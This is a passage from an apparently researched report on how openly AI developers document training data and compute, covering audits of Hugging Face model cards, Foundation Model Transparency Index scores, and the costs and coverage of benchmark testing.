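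In a newer study of the whole hub, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) queried the metadata of 1,922,385 models in August 2025. They found a dataset tag on 136,890 (7.1%) and a base-model tag on 29.6%. A dataset tag requires little disclosure, but a count of tags can also miss developers who describe their data in the card's text or in a paper.

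The share of models with dataset information is much higher among models that people use. From 2.94 million models, Erfan and colleagues selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each one they generated an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of details including the model's datasets, licence and links to papers. The software they used, from the security organisation OWASP, reads both the metadata and the model card. It found dataset information for 39.35% of the models. Among models with a link to a paper, the share was 64.93%.

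Part of the difference between 7.1% and 39.35% could come from the software, which may find datasets that have no tag. But Jewitt and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the tags. They took the models with at least one like and added the models those descend from, for a total of 152,246 models. About 26% of these linked to a dataset that the team could identify, though this count also included models that linked to one only through an ancestor's tag.

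Above a low level of popularity, the pages of more popular models don't seem more likely to name the training data. For *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected data on 28 February 2026 and kept 66,909 models that were at least six months old, took up at least 300 MiB and had at least two likes. They compared the top 10% with the bottom 80%, first by downloads in the previous 30 days and then by likes.

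The most downloaded models had much longer cards, with a median of 451 words against 234 for less downloaded models. Their cards also had more links to papers and GitHub, and more code examples, which help users run the model. Of 18 popular cards the researchers read, 17 had at least one block of code. However, popular models' cards were hardly more likely to name a dataset, by either measure of popularity. The association was below 0.1 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and the paper treats values that low as negligible.

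Chae and colleagues found something similar for safety. Among their 500 models, downloads predicted almost none of the variation in how many safety-related words a card contained, and the developer was a better predictor. Meta's and Google's cards had many such words, while Qwen's had few. If data disclosure follows the same pattern, one large developer changing its template would improve disclosure more than thousands of small uploaders filling in a field. This is only a plausible guess, because the audits don't break down dataset naming by developer.

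None of these dataset counts is reliable for language models alone. The bill-of-materials study breaks its figure down by task and gives 37.5% for text generation. But 84% of its sample carries that label, which seems too high. In Wu and colleagues' comparison by downloads, fewer than half of the models were language models of any kind, although their sample had different filters. The software may default to text generation when a model has no task label.

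### From a filled field to a claim someone can check

The audits found that many model pages have a card but leave fields blank, and that many completed fields don't give information an outsider can check.

In Erfan and colleagues' files, 99.99% of models have a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 (0.22%) have one with more than a placeholder. Such a uniform result suggests that the extraction software inserts the placeholder itself, so the figure can't be used to count useful cards. The software also found no models with training information in the field meant for it, and none with evaluation metrics or intended uses. Many cards contain these; Qwen's, for example, lists 25 benchmark scores. The zeros are therefore evidence about what the software can extract, as Erfan and colleagues partly acknowledge when they discuss its limits.

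The overall scores from the same software have another weakness. The software awards up to 100 points for completeness, and the average was 54.31. No model scored below 46.60, because every file earns points for basics such as a name and a version number. The highest score was 68.70, and many of the 269 models that reached it were GGUF conversions. A repository can therefore get the top score by having tidy metadata, even if its uploader knows nothing about how the original developer trained the model.

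Inconsistent headings make it harder for software to find information in model cards, because a program that looks for one heading will miss most sections with other titles. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, studied 100 Hugging Face model cards in December 2025 and counted 947 different section titles. Information about training appeared under 38 names and information about usage under 97.

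The researchers also judged whether each card's information in 11 categories, including training data, was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards had some information on architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, though often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how the model arrives at its outputs. Separating "detailed" from "mentioned" is an improvement on counting fields. But the researchers describe their sample only as diverse in type, size and use, and it included only models with cards. In 2025, a third of the models on the hub had no card. The percentages are therefore not estimates for the hub, or even for all models with cards.

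Mamirov and colleagues then built an automated scorecard, drawing on the EU AI Act's documentation requirements and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers. Software searches the web for evidence about a model, and three language models vote on whether each item is detailed, mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The largest developers scored about 80%, while most others scored below 60%. These totals are a poor measure of training disclosure because training data, its processing and a related item together account for only 15 of the 100 points, so a developer that published nothing about its data could still score 85.

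Naming a dataset is more useful if others can find it. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names from the models they traced and matched 10,193 of them to datasets on Hugging Face. The other 19% may include misspelled names, deleted datasets and datasets hosted elsewhere. Licence information was also often incomplete. Of 4,077 models labelled with one of three standard permissive licences, only 4.2% came with the full licence text, although all three licences require people to pass it on.

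Even when a model card names a public dataset, the name doesn't show how much of the data the developer used or how they filtered it. The strictest label in *Economies of Open Intelligence* requires only that the main datasets be named and public. The share of models with enough information for someone to repeat the training must therefore be lower than any of the figures for named datasets, but how much lower is unknown because none of the audits reports how many cards give the proportions or filtering steps.

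For a derivative, the reader also needs to know which model it came from, since the documentation may be on the base model's page. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) considered this from the perspective of librarians who want to preserve and cite models. In May 2026 they collected 191,375 repositories, mostly of small models and derivatives, and 2,214 research papers about such models.

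Experts checked the evidence of which earlier model a model was derived from in 200 cases. The evidence was good enough to identify the family, such as Llama or Qwen, in 79% of cases, but a single main base model in only 28%. These cases were a test of the study's coding rules, so neither figure is an estimate for the whole hub. A reader who knows only that a model belongs to the Qwen family can't tell which of Qwen's many releases to look up, and different releases may have different training data. Papers don't reliably supply the missing information either, as only 5.6% of those in the study linked directly to a Hugging Face repository.

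### Why the percentages differ

| Audit | Models and date | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oreamuno and colleagues | All 55,280 on the hub, July 2022 | A card that is not empty | 39.6% |
| Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million, 2025 | A card | 67.0% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded, January 2026 | A card | 99.6% |
| Jewitt and colleagues | 1.92 million, August 2025 | A dataset tag in the metadata | 7.1% |
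| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Dataset information found by software | 39.4% |
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Hand-read sample of 2,875, downloads in 2025 | Main datasets named and public, weighted by downloads | 39.8% |

The percentages depend most on which models an audit includes. The hub contains a huge number of repositories that hardly anyone uses, and only 7.7% had at least one like in August 2025. Including these little-used repositories lowers every percentage, which explains most of the gap between 67.0% and 99.6% for cards and probably much of the gap between 7.1% and 39.4% for datasets.

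The disclosure rate also depends on whether models are weighted by downloads. If one model out of ten names its data and that model receives 90% of the downloads, disclosure covers 10% of models but 90% of downloads. The near match between 39.4% and 39.8% in the last two rows is therefore a coincidence, because one is a share of models and the other a share of downloads. They also come from different years and different tests. The 39.4% includes any dataset the software could find, whereas the 39.8% includes only cases where a person confirmed that the main datasets are public.

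An audit's results also depend on how the pages are read. Counting tags is quick enough to cover two million models, but it misses anything developers wrote outside the tags. Human annotators can follow a link to a paper and recognise that "web data" is evasive, but they can cover only a few thousand models. Software that reads the text falls between these two methods, and its errors can affect a whole column of results, as the zeros in the bill-of-materials study show.

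These differences make it risky to treat the figures as a trend. The gap between 7.1% in August 2025 and 39.4% in 2026 comes mainly from which models the researchers counted and how. Only *Economies of Open Intelligence* applies one method across several years, so the decline it reports is the best evidence of change over time, despite the problem with derivatives. The 7.1% figure is the most relevant to the hub as a whole, as long as readers treat it as the share of models with a tag. There is no equivalent figure for widely used language models in late 2026, because the hand-read sample ends in August 2025 and mixes chatbots with image generators and search tools.

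## Transparency scores for large developers

Audits of model pages record a few facts about thousands of models. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT instead ask 100 questions about each of a few large companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the third and apparently latest edition, scored thirteen companies and found a mean of 40.69 out of 100. The paper appeared in a journal in 2026, so citations with that date refer to the same scores.

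### How the index works

Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question, worth one point, about the company's flagship model as of May 2025. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing and other resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its testing, and 36 cover its distribution and use. For example, a developer can earn one point for naming the five largest public datasets in the training data and another for describing the data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it.

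Only information from the company itself counts as evidence, so a press report about a company's data does not raise its score. Seven companies, including IBM, Meta and AI21 Labs, wrote reports addressing each indicator. For the other six, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers searched websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their draft scores or disclose more information, which raised the average score by 9.7 points.

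The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, against 25 for the rest. Part of the gap is because staff can disclose unpublished information. But these companies also seem to be more open in general. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log, they averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's scores are reasonable measures of what an outsider could find, but might have been higher if the companies had submitted reports.

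A company can earn a point without making the information public, by stating that it lacks a figure, such as its energy use, and naming the supplier that has it. A summary of a dataset's contents, such as a list of sources, also leaves out the practices, standards and reasoning behind the dataset. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that accountability depends on knowing these too.

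### What the open-weight developers disclosed

Five of the thirteen flagship models had open weights. The table converts the paper's percentages into points for the three groups of indicators most closely related to training disclosure. "Data acquisition" covers where the data came from and how the developer obtained it. "Data properties" covers the data's size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders could access or replicate it.

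| Developer and model | Total (of 100) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Compute (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of all thirteen companies | 40.7 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

One passage of the paper gives Meta 28 points, but 31 is the figure that fits the published mean.

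DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned their only point for data properties by stating the size of the dataset. Alibaba earned its only compute point by naming itself as its compute provider.

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's three editions. IBM was the only company to release its training code. It put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and only $2 million for the final pretraining run. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was also the only company to give outside parties, such as auditors, access to its training data. The indicator requires access only for a third party, so a company can get full marks without making the data public. The Stanford centres that house the index have partnerships with IBM and Google. The paper discloses these partnerships and says they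 did not affect the scores.

Open-weight developers scored 50 on average, and closed developers scored 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs raised the open-weight average, and the median open-weight developer scored 32, compared with 37 for the median closed developer. The groups are so small that one company can move the average by many points. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba ranked eighth, ninth and tenth of the thirteen developers, and they matter more to users of open-weight models than their number suggests. Alibaba's Qwen family, for example, has more derivatives than any other.

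Open-weight developers earn some of their points almost automatically by releasing their models. All five earned points for describing their model's basic properties and architecture. Software needs the architecture to run the weights, so a developer that publishes the weights can hardly keep the architecture secret, though it can easily hide what data the model was trained on.

The index also leaves out many developers of open-weight models. It excludes nonprofits, so Ai2 has no score. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, did not respond, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Baidu declined to take part. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models of September 2026. The index has not scored Z.ai or Moonshot, which developed the first two, and it scored predecessors of the other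 two.

### How much of the fall in scores is a real decline

The mean score fell by about 17 points, from 58 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) to 40.69 in the 2025 edition. Most of the fall came from a change in which companies were included. Nine of the fourteen developers in the 2024 edition were also in the 2025 edition, and their scores fell by only 5 to 6 points on average. The five developers that left had averaged roughly 63 points, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

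Even that smaller fall is hard to interpret, because Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports both times, scores fell by only 1 to 2 points on average, but some individual scores changed much more. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16.

The indicators changed too. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Several became stricter. In 2024 a developer could earn a point with any clear description of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically optimized in post-training. A company could therefore lose points without disclosing any less. The paper doesn't rescore the 2024 reports on the 2025 indicators, so the size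 of this effect is unknown.

The best evidence of a real decline is information that companies used to publish but no longer do. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ operations) and dataset size (1.2 trillion tokens) in 2024, but disclosed neither in 2025. Meta stopped describing its training stages and their objectives, and released no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral lost 37 points, partly because its flagship changed from the open-weight Mistral 7B to a closed model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

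Disclosure got worse at Meta and several other companies, and improved at IBM and Writer. The 17-point fall in the mean transparency score greatly overstates the change across the industry.

### Mozilla's comparison of sixteen releases

Mozilla reported in August 2026 that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's AI definition. The finding covers more recent models than the index and rests on a table with the marks "yes", "partial" and "no". Mozilla sampled well-known releases, so the result doesn't mean that no developer publishes its data. In the same report, Mozilla's chief technology officer praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model with its weights, data and training code.

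The ten criteria that Mozilla lists under the table come from the Open Source Initiative's older definition of open-source software, which covers source code and licences but doesn't mention training data. The finding is therefore best read as Mozilla's judgment about data recipes, not as a formal test against the Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Suitable licences are much more common than data recipes. The Initiative notes in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that five of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have licences it approves, but adds that this doesn't make them open-source AI.

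### Two releases item by item

The index's scores allow a detailed comparison of a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, and a leading American one, Llama 4. Both models were released in 2025, so they show the practices of two major developers but not the current state of the art.

| Item | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training data | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Mix of languages and subjects | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
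| Enough detail to replicate the data | No | No |
| Code for training | Not released | Not released |
| Operations used in the final run | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Hardware | Type and amount | Type only |
| Time | Length of the final run | 7.38 million processor-hours |
| Carbon emissions | Not disclosed | 1,999 tons of CO₂ equivalent |
| Cost of building the model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
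| Overlap between training data and benchmarks | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Risk test results at release | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Neither Meta nor DeepSeek earned the point for compute, but both gave enough information for a rough estimate. Meta reported 7.38 million processor-hours, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁰ processor-seconds. An H100 processor can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and large training runs typically reach perhaps 20% to 40% of that peak. Llama 4's training compute would then be between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. For DeepSeek, readers can multiply the number of processors by the length of the run to get processor-hours, then make the same calculation. They can't calculate the mix of languages in the training data or its overlap with benchmarks in a similar way. None of the thirteen companies disclosed that overlap, so readers can't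 rule out that the models were trained on the benchmark questions.

A total token count also doesn't show how much of the text came from other models. *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* (Tramel, 2026) lists the two quantities separately for flagship open-weight models. Databricks reported 12 trillion training tokens for its DBRX model, but the tracker has no figure for the synthetic share. xAI has disclosed neither number for Grok-1.

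Newer releases differ in what they disclose about later training. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on the American model Trinity Large, says that the developers first tested their data pipeline and training recipe on two smaller models. According to The Decoder, it also reports that they cut short a later fine-tuning phase, which covered tool use and tasks with many steps, because they had limited time on the computing cluster. Without this detail, outsiders wouldn't know that a weak score on an agent benchmark could reflect unfinished post-training rather than a limit of the pretrained model.

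Nvidia released training datasets and recipes for Nemotron 3 Super as well as the weights, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Nvidia also gives separate cutoff dates for the pretraining data (June 2025) and the fine-tuning data (February 2026). If a benchmark came out between those dates, its questions can't have leaked from it into the pretraining data, but they could be in the fine-tuning data.

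### Why developers withhold data

The index records some companies' own explanations for withholding information, but the most detailed come from Google and Anthropic, whose flagship models are closed. Other explanations are researchers' inferences about what companies could gain from secrecy.

Some developers cite **competition** as a reason for withholding information. Anthropic described information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators, and Google said that compute figures, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets. This argument has some merit even for a developer that releases its weights, because the data recipe can help a rival build its next model. Wan and colleagues point out that IBM disclosed everything the index asks about data and compute, so the market does not force developers to be secretive. But IBM sells to businesses and advertises the trustworthiness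 of its models, Nvidia earns most of its money from computing hardware, and Ai2 is a nonprofit. A company that depends on selling access to its models could lose more by publishing its recipe. Competition is a weaker reason for withholding basic figures, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish the size of their datasets and still compete.

Wan and colleagues suggest that **copyright suits** discourage developers from describing their training data, because a list of sources could help a plaintiff. This is plausible, but secrecy doesn't reliably protect developers. Anthropic earned none of the five points for data properties and still agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Some projects accept the legal risk and publish their data. LLM360, a project at the university MBZUAI, released all of the data for its 70-billion-parameter model K2-V2, including 12 trillion tokens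 for pretraining (Brand and Lambert, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the Open Source Initiative's argument that requiring full release would limit open-source AI to small datasets, but it doesn't show that every developer could legally do the same.

The Open Source Initiative cites privacy law as an obstacle to sharing datasets, although Wan and colleagues do not list privacy among the reasons they report from Google or Anthropic. Privacy is a good reason not to publish medical records or users' conversations, but it doesn't justify withholding a token count or a breakdown by language, which identify nobody. Eight of the thirteen companies disclosed none of the index's five data properties.

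Some developers may also withhold training information because of their **use of other models' outputs**, though this is an inference. A developer that trained on a rival's outputs without permission would have an obvious motive not to disclose it. American officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, have expressed concern about Chinese "distillation" of American models, according to Huxiu's *孙占卿：美国AI“开源”转向，背后是一场应对中国崛起的“双轨竞争”* (2026). Much distillation is legitimate, however. In July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, defended it as a common technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with unlawful extraction from closed models, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Developers can also use a model whose licence permits training on its outputs. LLM360, for example,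 disclosed that it generated K2-V2's fine-tuning examples with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

Google gives safety as a reason for not disclosing details of its training data. Attackers who know which websites a developer collects can plant text there to corrupt a future model, an attack called data poisoning. This is a better argument against publishing a list of websites before training than against describing a finished dataset, though a developer that reuses its sources still has some reason for caution. Secrecy also creates a safety risk, because outsiders can't search for planted text in data they don't have. When the data includes dangerous material, a developer can describe its filters without publishing what they removed. Google and Anthropic already disclose how they protect their weights from theft, and it is hard to see why revealing the proportions of languages in a dataset would be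 more dangerous.

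## What benchmarking costs and how many models receive it

Outsiders can measure what a model does even if its developer doesn't say how it was trained. Yet most models on Hugging Face have no published benchmark score, and people often blame the cost of testing. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face article by members of the EvalEval Coalition, a research group, argues that cost now determines who can test AI systems independently. Cost is a good explanation for missing scores on agent benchmarks, but not for missing scores on static benchmarks, which can cost less than a dollar to run.

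### The parts of the bill

The cost of running one model on one benchmark is roughly

cost = N × R × (T_in × P_in + T_out × P_out + G)

where N is the number of tasks, R is how many times the tester repeats each one, T_in and T_out are the tokens the model reads and writes per attempt, P_in and P_out are the prices per token, and G is the cost of grading one attempt. The total bill is the sum over all models and benchmarks. Testers who run a model on rented processors pay for GPU-hours instead of tokens.

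*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) estimates the cost of a typical static benchmark, assuming 1,000 questions, each asked once, with 100 tokens read and 20 written per question. Testing a cheap model, priced at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, would cost 1.8 cents with no charge for grading. At $3 and $15 per million, with a second model grading the answers and adding 60% to the token count, the cost is 96 cents. The paper's most expensive case comes to $1.60.

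A model can answer a multiple-choice question in 20 tokens, but reasoning models write out long working first. If a model used 5,000 tokens on each of 1,000 questions, the output alone would cost $75 at $15 per million tokens. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models and publishes rankings, spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models and about $2,400 testing more than 80 others, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That is an average of about $430 for each reasoning model and at most $30 for each of the others.

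Agent benchmarks cost more because the model usually reprocesses the history of its work at every step. If each step adds *a* tokens, *k* steps require *a* × *k*(*k* + 1)/2 input tokens. A task with fifty steps of 1,000 tokens each therefore uses about 1.3 million input tokens, which cost about $3.80 at $3 per million. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but the cost of a task still grows faster than the number of steps.

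Artificial Analysis's main index currently has nine evaluations with a total of 5,156 tasks. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company repeats some tasks three or five times, for a total of 6,252 attempts per model. In one evaluation, an agent can take up to 500 turns on a task, and other AI models then grade its work.

The model's price affects the cost even more. For an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an average cost per task of $0.04 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.99 for GPT-5.5 and $3.25 for Claude Fable 5. At those rates, running 5,156 tasks would cost about $200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $17,000 with Claude Fable 5. These totals are only rough estimates because the tasks have since changed.

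Testers also choose how much an agent may spend on each task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that reporting a score at a fixed budget works well if scores level off at fairly low spending. If scores keep rising as spending increases, a small budget understates what the model can do, and no particular budget gives a definitive score.

### What testers have actually paid

HELM, a 2022 Stanford project, was an early attempt to test many language models under the same conditions. It covered 30 models and 42 scenarios. According to Hugging Face, fees for models available only as a service ranged from $85 to $10,926 per model, and open models took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours each. The whole project cost roughly $100,000, or about $3,300 per model. Researchers later found that a small fraction of the computing would have produced nearly the same ranking, so a static test today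 need not cost as much as HELM did.

The best public figures on the cost of benchmarking agents come from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service for about $40,000. The 21,730 attempts used 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 tokens and $1.84 per attempt.

The $40,000 total works out to about $4,400 for each of the nine models. That is more than a single round of tests would cost, because the team ran some models at two levels of reasoning effort and some benchmarks with more than one scaffold (the prompts, tools and control software that turn a model into an agent). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a more useful figure, a median of roughly $800 to test one agent on eight of the nine benchmarks. The same paper puts the total for 242 runs at about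 $46,000. Hugging Face calls this an independent reproduction of the $40,000 figure, but it doesn't confirm that figure, because the paper took its costs from the leaderboard's own records after more runs had appeared there.

The cost of a run depends heavily on the scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, but their scores differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of this benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

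Hugging Face's article gives ranges for single runs of several agent benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What one run covers | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 web tasks | $5 to $1,610 |
| GAIA | Questions that require web search and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
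| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

Spending more on the GAIA benchmark did not reliably lead to a better score. One agent built on OpenAI's o3 cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while another agent cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%.

PaperBench shows how much grading can add to the cost of a benchmark. Running an agent built on OpenAI's o1 costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading the results with a small model adds $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total. Grading them with o1 would add about $830 per paper, more than twice the cost of running the agent. Because many groups cannot afford the full benchmark, OpenAI also made a version that checks only the code, without running it.

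Most of these figures are for a single run, which can be misleading. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row. Running the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. By April 2026, the leaderboard's team had paused tests of new models to work on reliability, which was already reducing the number of models with any score.

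These totals exclude staff time. Kapoor and colleagues say that, before they built shared software for the task, setting up one agent benchmark could take a person a week.

### Why cheaper tokens have not lowered the bill

Token prices have fallen quickly, but newer models use more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *The Price of Progress*. They took token counts from test runs by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, and multiplied them by the lowest prices that hosting companies offered between April 2024 and November 2025. The benchmarks were a set of competition mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair.

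For each benchmark, they fitted the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)), a transformation that spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the cost changes over time for models with the same score.

The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on the mathematics problems, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7, but its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are compatible with no fall.

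Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can be true because if the price of computing falls to a tenth but the new record-holder uses 100 times as much of it, the bill is ten times higher. Across all the models in the dataset, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or increased. The range of 3 to 18 is rough, since the paper's samples include only five to seven record-holders per benchmark.

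Someone who tests every new open-weight release can't count on large savings. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, rather than only the best-value ones, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 1.2 a year, and the interval around that estimate includes no change. They suggest that developers designed many of the models for other goals, such as speed.

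Rising costs can help explain why new leading models lack scores, but not why millions of older and smaller models do, and these make up most of the hub's untested models. An old model doesn't start using more tokens, so the cost of testing it should fall roughly as fast as hardware costs, which the paper estimates are falling 30% a year. Testing these models is also inexpensive to begin with. Among the models that were at some point the best value on GPQA Diamond, the median cost of a complete run was eight cents.

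### How many models have scores

Hugging Face hosted 2.96 million public models of all types in July 2026. The table compares the number of models in each of the main collections of benchmark scores with that total. The shares are approximate because some collections include closed models that aren't on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face includes image generators and search tools that language benchmarks can't be used to test.

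| Collection | Models with scores | Share of 2.96 million | Who chooses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 2023 to 2025 | Over 11,000 | 0.4% | Users who submit models | Hugging Face |
| Artificial Analysis | Over 90 in 2025, probably several hundred now | 0.03% or less | The company | The company |
| Epoch AI, GPQA Diamond, 2025 | 93 in the price study | 0.003% | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |
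| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 to April 2025 | 243 | 0.008% | Its operators and the developers | Its operators, with free votes from visitors |
| Every Eval Ever, May 2026 | 22,235 | 0.8% | Whoever ran or contributed the tests | The original testers |
| Community Evals, GPQA scores from Every Eval Ever | At most 4,662 | 0.2% | Anyone, but model owners can hide results | The original testers |

The Open LLM Leaderboard was the largest effort to test open-weight models under the same conditions. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations* describes its purpose as providing reproducible scores and separating real progress from marketing. Users submitted models, and Hugging Face tested them on its own computers. The company's evaluation team puts the total at more than 11,000 models. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* has about 7,260 entries for the first version, and the data that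 Batzner and colleagues collected imply 4,574 models for the second.

The leaderboard, a free service that accepted submissions from the public, closed in March 2025, as burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face. The hub then had between one and two million models, and the leaderboard had tested about 0.6% to 1.1% of them.

**Artificial Analysis** chooses and tests models at its own expense. Every Eval Ever contains 8,104 results from its data feed. These include about ten scores for each fully tested model, plus figures on price and speed, so they probably cover several hundred models.

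Epoch AI also runs its own tests. The price study by Gundlach and colleagues covers the 93 models whose Epoch results they could match to a price. That count includes some models more than once because Epoch tested them at different reasoning levels. Only 19 models had SWE-bench Verified results, and almost all of the models Epoch tested on that benchmark were closed.

On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 243 models from 42 providers over 16 months, and found that a few favoured providers could test many versions privately and publish only the best. In 2025, LMArena, which runs the site, reported a total of more than 400 models, but that includes image generators and other types. More than 300 evaluations took place before the models were released, so the site is partly a testing service for developers.

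These small collections look larger when compared with a list of prominent models. Lambert and Brand's list has about 1,500 open-weight language models, of which Epoch's sample could include at most 6% and Chatbot Arena's total at most 16%.

**Every Eval Ever** collects other people's evaluation results and converts them to a common format. Its total of 22,235 models includes many closed ones and counts some models twice under different spellings, such as "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems, and GPT-4o alone has 4,443 results.

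The collection covers 2,273 benchmarks, so testing every model on all of them would produce 50.5 million results. It contains about 230,000, less than 0.5% of that total. Many of the missing combinations of model and benchmark would make no sense, but two models chosen at random probably have no benchmark in common.

Evaluation coverage is clearer when measured on a single benchmark. Every Eval Ever lists 4,662 results under GPQA, equal to about 0.16% of the number of models on the hub. Of these, 4,574 appear to come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The remaining 88 don't include every result from other sources, because Artificial Analysis's GPQA scores are listed separately. Even so, most open-weight models with a comparable GPQA score have one because of the leaderboard, which closed in March 2025.

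Some published scores are also hard to compare. Meta's LLaMA 65B has scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a knowledge test, because researchers used different testing software. Every Eval Ever records both scores. About 99% of its results don't identify the service that ran the model, though the choice of service can affect the score.

**Community Evals** is Hugging Face's replacement for a central leaderboard. It began as a beta feature in February 2026 and displays existing results rather than running new tests, according to InfoQ (2026). EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that anyone can propose a score for any model. A badge marks each score as author-submitted, community-submitted or independently verified. The coalition's tool for copying results from Every Eval Ever supports four benchmarks, including GPQA, and could add GPQA scores to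 at most 4,662 model pages. A model's owner can reject or hide scores, so the pages are a less reliable source for unflattering results.

### What it would cost to test the rest

Suppose a set of static tests costs $10 per model and a set of agent tests costs $1,000.

| Models tested | Static, at $10 each | Agent, at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| All 2.96 million repositories | $29.6 million | $2.96 billion |
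| The 44,000 with 99.2% of downloads | $440,000 | $44 million |

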